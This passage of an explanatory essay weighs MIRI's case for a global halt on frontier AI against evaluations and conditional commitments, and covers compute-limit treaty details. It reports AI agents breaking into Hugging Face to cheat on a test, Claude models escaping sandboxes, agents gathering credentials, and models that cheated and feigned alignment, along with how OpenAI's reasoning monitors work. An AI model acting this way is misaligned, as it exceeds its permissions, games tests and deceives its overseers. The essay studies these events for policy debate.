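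Mowshowitz raises another problem of timing. In its safety report on GPT-5.6 Sol, published on 9 July, OpenAI rated the model below the Critical level for hacking, partly because it had failed to carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets unaided. Two days later, agents running mostly on an unreleased research model broke into Hugging Face. Mowshowitz concludes that this model had to count as Critical, though he concedes that one could question whether Hugging Face counts as well defended. Either way, the published result covered the model OpenAI was releasing, while the main danger came from another model inside the company.

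### Limited harm and a short pause

The damage was small compared with the catastrophes that evaluations are meant to prevent. The agents were looking for data that would help them cheat on the test, and they obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products. Booth notes that similar behaviour inside a hospital or power grid could have been much worse. In September OpenAI still considered the incident the most severe activity of its kind by its models, according to its *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*.

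The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* describes similar accidents at Anthropic, in which Claude models hacked into three organisations from supposedly sealed environments, beginning as early as April. These accidents make it harder to blame the July incident on one company's carelessness.

OpenAI did slow down afterwards. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and a longer hold on its largest planned training run. The company cited the incident and early evidence that Astra might be at the Critical level. Smaller training runs and product work continued. Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) calls the pause the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety, but also quotes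 the company telling reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

This delay was partly due to the test of Astra. The evaluation that went wrong in July contributed much less, because it continued through six weeks of warning signs until a break-in stopped it.

The new rules address that failure. OpenAI now monitors the written reasoning of its more capable models in all training and evaluations that involve tools. Staff are expected to pause the activity after the most serious alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, because the company had improved its monitors using what it learned from this incident. The monitoring also depends on models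 continuing to reason in ways that overseers can read.

Outsiders can do little to check whether the lessons are the right ones. California and New York require companies to report safety incidents only when the potential harm is very high, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, so OpenAI's disclosure was voluntary. OpenAI did invite METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to investigate. Jackson and Ford (2026) report in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that three researchers had six days to study the behaviour of some 1,200 agents. They could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the signs in May, and they had no access to the model behind 95% of the agents.

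### What MIRI and others took from it

MIRI commented that the incident may be an example of instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to seek the same useful things, such as money, access and freedom from interference. Mowshowitz, who quoted the comment in July, thought the incident illustrated the idea but was not a pure case, because everything the model did seemed to lead directly to its target. OpenAI reported in its August account that some agents had stopped working on their own tasks and begun gathering access and passwords that might be useful to the group. That is closer to what MIRI had in mind, although other agents refused to take part.

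Yudkowsky has long expected such events. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, the blogger Scott Alexander paraphrases his usual response, which is that he has imagined this course of events too often for any of it to affect him. Alexander finds some hope in the reaction, since people who had ignored the danger began to take it seriously once it had happened. He expects a few more warnings like this, but not from a real superintelligence, which would understand the value of giving none. One of the outside investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, was less confident of more warnings even in the near future and thought this major one might be the last.

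## Why MIRI asks for a halt instead of testing and deploying

Even if an evaluation works perfectly and detects a danger in time, the developer still has to fix it. With Astra, OpenAI had remedies available, such as tighter security and monitoring, and it released the model within four weeks of its warning. MIRI believes that nobody has a comparable remedy for a misaligned superintelligence and that finding one could take decades.

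The value of an alarm therefore depends on how long developers can stop. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Either pause would leave enough time for a four-week fix, but not for a problem that takes decades to solve. This is why MIRI wants a halt that covers every country, has no fixed end, and begins before any alarm.

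### What Soares expected of the companies

Soares made an early version of this argument in October 2023, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit. The government had asked seven companies to describe their safety policies, and he reviewed six of the answers in MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses*. His main objection was that the companies planned to keep scaling up by default, and even the most careful gave only vague conditions for stopping. He wanted them to stop scaling unless they really needed to continue, and to state in advance what would count as a need. He gave every company an F, though he thought Anthropic's policy was the best and welcomed any stated conditions for a pause as a first step.

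Soares called evaluations "at least harmless" and thought their main value was that they might make the need for a shutdown obvious sooner. They might also slow the race a little. He was more worried about what would happen after a test revealed a danger. He had seen little discussion of what anyone would do if the leading companies announced that they could not safely proceed and small research groups were not far behind, and he did not expect the problems to be easy to fix. He urged governments to plan for that case, to limit and monitor computing power, and to appoint independent actuaries to estimate the risk each company imposes, so that the public would not have to rely on the companies' own claims.

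A month earlier, Soares had been less sure that evaluations were harmless. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety, was planning to pay for better measurements of what language models can do. Ajeya Cotra, who worked there, asked 47 experienced people in the field whether this would do more good than harm. Of the 30 who replied, 25 were positive or leaned that way. Soares answered "No idea". He saw a good chance that evaluations would create a false sense of security, and he knew of no workable plan for reacting when dangerous capabilities arrived.

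He predicted that developers would then do one of two things. They might carry on, perhaps after training their systems against the tools meant to reveal their inner workings, which would remove the warning signs but not the danger. Or they might realise how much trouble they were in, slow down sharply and look for a different route, such as running a copy of a human brain on a computer. He thought it would be better to put hard limits on capabilities straight away. Evaluations could help people set those limits and check for violations, but he did not expect people to use evaluations that way.

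### Red lines and the pressure to move them

In 2024 MIRI moved its main effort from alignment research to policy and communications. Its communications strategy set the goal of convincing the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. MIRI feared that the usual political bargaining would weaken strong laws until they were ineffective, so it decided to state its full position bluntly. It also expected that by the time anyone could demonstrate the capabilities that worried MIRI most, it would be too late to act, though it supported other groups' efforts to demonstrate weaker precursors. Meanwhile, it asked governments and companies to build an "off-switch", meaning the agreements, procedures and controls on computing power that they would need if they later decided to stop.

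Barnett and Thiergart asked for something more modest that year. They admitted that they had no adequate answer for how to make AI systems safe, and offered "conservative red lines" as one of several partial improvements. A company would promise to halt development if an evaluation found a specified capability, and to stay halted until it could make a more principled case for safety. Trusted outsiders would check that it kept the promise. Because tests miss some capabilities, the company would have to set the red lines much lower than if tests were reliable.

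Barnett and Thiergart also foresaw how such a promise might fail. Once a test indicates danger, the company has strong economic and political reasons to accept a quick, incomplete fix. It may also argue that the science of evaluation is too young to justify stopping. The essay *Smokey this is not Nam or already over the red line* describes a similar pattern, in which people argue about definitions after a model with a dangerous capability is already in use. The dispute over whether Hugging Face counted as a well-defended target, and therefore whether OpenAI's internal model was Critical, fits this pattern. OpenAI's decision on Astra does not, because the company paused some work while it was still unsure.

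A red line also shifts the burden of proof. Critics have to show that a model is dangerous until it crosses the line in a test, and then the company has to show that the model is safe. MIRI's halt would put the burden on developers from the start.

### What Anthropic did when its threshold came near

Anthropic is a good test of these predictions because Soares rated its policy highest in 2023. He had asked what a company would do if it faced danger with competitors close behind. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause even if its rivals did not.

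In November 2026 Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop, because its remaining promise to delay applies only when no competitor is close. OpenAI had released Astra two months earlier, so it would have been hard to show that no competitor was close.

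Soares was right that a company might reach such a point without a plan for stopping. His darker prediction, that developers would train the warning signs away, doesn't fit what Anthropic did here, since it declared the threshold met before its current models had shown the full effect. Anthropic also argues reasonably that pausing alone would achieve little, and MIRI's estimate of six months supports this. But if that is true, a company's promise to pause alone never offered much protection.

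### How the halt would work

Scher and colleagues on MIRI's Technical Governance Team drafted their agreement to show what a worldwide halt could look like. They would have preferred to limit training by what the finished model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training. Their agreement instead limits the computation used for training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic arithmetic steps.

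| Computation used in training | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Developers need no approval |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Inspectors from the United States and China must approve the run, and the coalition may monitor it |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Countries ban the run |
| Above 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Countries ban the run |

The upper limit is slightly below the training compute developers were using for models near the state of the art in August 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. People could keep using existing models.

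To enforce the limits, governments would have to locate every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and bring it into a declared facility that inspectors can visit, all within 120 days. The threshold of 16 fits the training limits. One H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second in realistic use, so 16 would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but need two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with a small, unmonitored cluster could therefore run modest experiments but would find it impractical to break the main limit.

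That protection would weaken if research continued. Better algorithms have historically cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. After four years at that pace, developers would need 3⁴ = 81 times less computation, and the two-year run on 16 chips would take nine days. The draft therefore also bans research that advances general AI towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to make the limits last. They expect only thousands or tens of thousands of people to have the necessary skills, few enough for governments to check through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

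The United States and China would lead the coalition, and each would verify compliance independently. If a country tried to build superintelligence, whether or not it had signed, members would begin with measures such as sanctions. The draft permits cyber sabotage and military strikes on AI hardware as a last resort.

Evaluations would still have a role. The coalition's technical staff could test models trained within the limits, and lower the limits if small training runs began to produce dangerous abilities or a new prompting method got much more out of an old model. They could also order a pause if a monitored run showed worrying capabilities. A lower bound on a model's abilities is enough for these uses. But passing a test would not entitle a developer to train a larger model. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers have a record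 of success over several years, experts agree that their methods would work on superintelligence, and controls against misuse are strong.

### Why MIRI would not wait for a clearer warning

Scher and colleagues object to waiting until tests show that a halt is necessary, even if the machinery for one is built now, because someone could train a dangerous model first. Governments would then have to control everyone who could run that model as well as everyone who might train another. By then, chips would also have spread further, and states might have built secret data centres.

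In any case, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that the warning would be clear. In *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to their book, they compare AI developers to alchemists who see their colleagues go mad but don't realise that mercury is poisoning them. They think plenty of warning signs have already appeared, including Claude models that cheated on coding problems and pretended to be aligned. They write that clearer signs may still come, but would be much more useful if people had already started preparing.

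This is a stronger argument for preparing than for halting immediately. A government that had already located the chips and trained the inspectors could stop work much faster than one starting from nothing. But it would still have to stop before the dangerous model existed. The previous section's difficulty with precursors applies here too, because nobody knows how much time the last clear warning will leave.

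### The case for conditional commitments

Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, defended the companies' policies in 2023 as a compromise between people with different views of the risk. He did not think the world could feasibly clamp down on AI development unconditionally, so he focused on a conditional version, in which developers would have to stop unless they could demonstrate safety. He thought compromising with people who wanted less caution was the most likely way to make progress.

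Such a rule can attract people who disagree about the future. Someone who expects dangerous capabilities within two years can support it, and so can someone who thinks they will never arrive, because they expect the rule never to be triggered. In December 2024, the Carnegie Endowment published a more detailed account of these "if-then commitments". It centres on "tripwire capabilities", which could pose serious catastrophic risks and would therefore trigger strong, potentially costly safeguards. Other defenders argued that voluntary rules also make it easier to legislate, because governments are good at extending a standard that some companies already follow to the rest.

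Campaigners for a moratorium complained that companies could now present their policies as the sensible middle ground and a halt as an extreme demand. Anthropic's experience points to another weakness, which is that a sceptic may sign because the condition seems remote, then lose that reason as the condition approaches and the rule begins to matter.

The case against one company stopping alone is harder to dispute. On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander estimated that removing any one company would slow AI progress by less than 10%. That company's researchers and computing power might even move to the leading project and speed it up, while the most safety-conscious company lost its influence. He would rather companies declare they will stop if all their competitors do, lobby for a coordinated slowdown, and develop technology to verify one. MIRI can accept most of this, since it also thinks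 a halt has to be global to work.

A deeper disagreement is about how much partial measures can achieve. The philosopher William MacAskill, whose criticism of the book prompted *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, considers the risk of an AI takeover high but not extreme, perhaps 1% to 40%. He favours doing many things that each help a little. Scher and colleagues regard even a 10% chance of extinction as unacceptable, so they would consider a halt justified across much of his range. To change their minds, he would have to show that the smaller measures reduce the risk enough.

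Alexander describes another alternative, from a group of forecasters at the AI Futures Project. In its "Plan A", the leading countries agree to slow down but continue to raise capabilities carefully, use AI to help with alignment research, and reach superintelligence within a decade or two. Scher and colleagues reply that early AIs may be too weak to solve alignment, that stronger ones would be more dangerous, and that developers may be unable to align or control either. Under their own plan, if alignment researchers can work only with weaker models, they will struggle to show that their methods would succeed on superintelligence.

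### Whether governments could enforce a treaty

MIRI's own draft agreement contains many of the practical objections to a halt. Intelligence services can probably find a data centre with 10,000 advanced chips, but they may have difficulty locating sites with fewer than 100, and a state might hide chips from inspectors. The agreement also depends on AI training continuing to need large amounts of computation. Developers can already improve results by letting a trained model use more computation on each problem, and Scher and colleagues warn that further changes of this kind could make the agreement's limits inadequate.

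Arms control offers some encouragement, since countries have accepted inspections of nuclear and chemical facilities. But North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions. That treaty remains useful after such a failure, whereas MIRI thinks even one superintelligence anywhere would be too many. The draft would require a departing country to give up or disable its large chip clusters, but someone would have to enforce this. Leaders who suspected a secret project might have to choose between staying in an agreement that others could be violating and building superintelligence themselves.

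A halt would require officials to monitor chips, training runs and researchers, and an authoritarian government could use the same powers. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is worse, since a handful of people at a private company could end up controlling a superintelligence. That danger exists only if someone could control a superintelligence, which MIRI mostly doubts, but the answer may matter to readers who are more hopeful about alignment.

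### Test results and the "Pacing the Frontier" letter

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for the agreement they propose. Someone must persuade them, and evaluations could help. Barnett and Thiergart note that test results give people with different views a shared reference point and can build support for restrictions. Open Philanthropy similarly hoped that the new tests it funded would bring researchers with very different starting views closer to agreement on whether extreme capabilities and risks were plausible soon, according to *Open Phil releases RFPs for LLM benchmarks and forecasting*. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause, is sceptical. She argues that the public and lawmakers know too little about frontier AI to see what a scientific result implies, so campaigners must attach specific policies to it.

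In late July 2026, about a week after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face incident, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,224 signatures when Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026). The signatories warned that companies might be close to automating AI research and that competition discouraged each of them from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

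Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the letter, and both companies endorsed it. By an early count, about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed. The signatories' request is close to the "off-switch" that MIRI had asked for two years earlier.

Soares called the letter progress but thought it played down the danger. He described experts as divided over whether AI's chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%. If engineers disagreed like this about a bridge collapsing, he wrote, they would close it immediately. He also objected to the letter's mention of security measures and oversight, because he did not believe either could restrain a self-improving superintelligence. He wanted the signatories to say that society may need the option to stop before automated research accelerates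 out of control.

Mowshowitz preferred Soares's wording on the merits but thought many fewer people would have signed the letter if it had used the word "stop". Alexander was more impatient and told Soares to "take the W", meaning to accept the victory.

The letter is modest evidence that people can agree to prepare for a slowdown without agreeing on when it should begin. The signatories cited no evaluation result and based their argument mainly on what the companies expected from automated research, which gives some support to Elmore's doubts about relying on test scores to persuade people. But tests could matter more if governments build the tools for a slowdown. MIRI would use those tools immediately, while signatories who want only the option to slow down would first need some evidence that it was time to do so.
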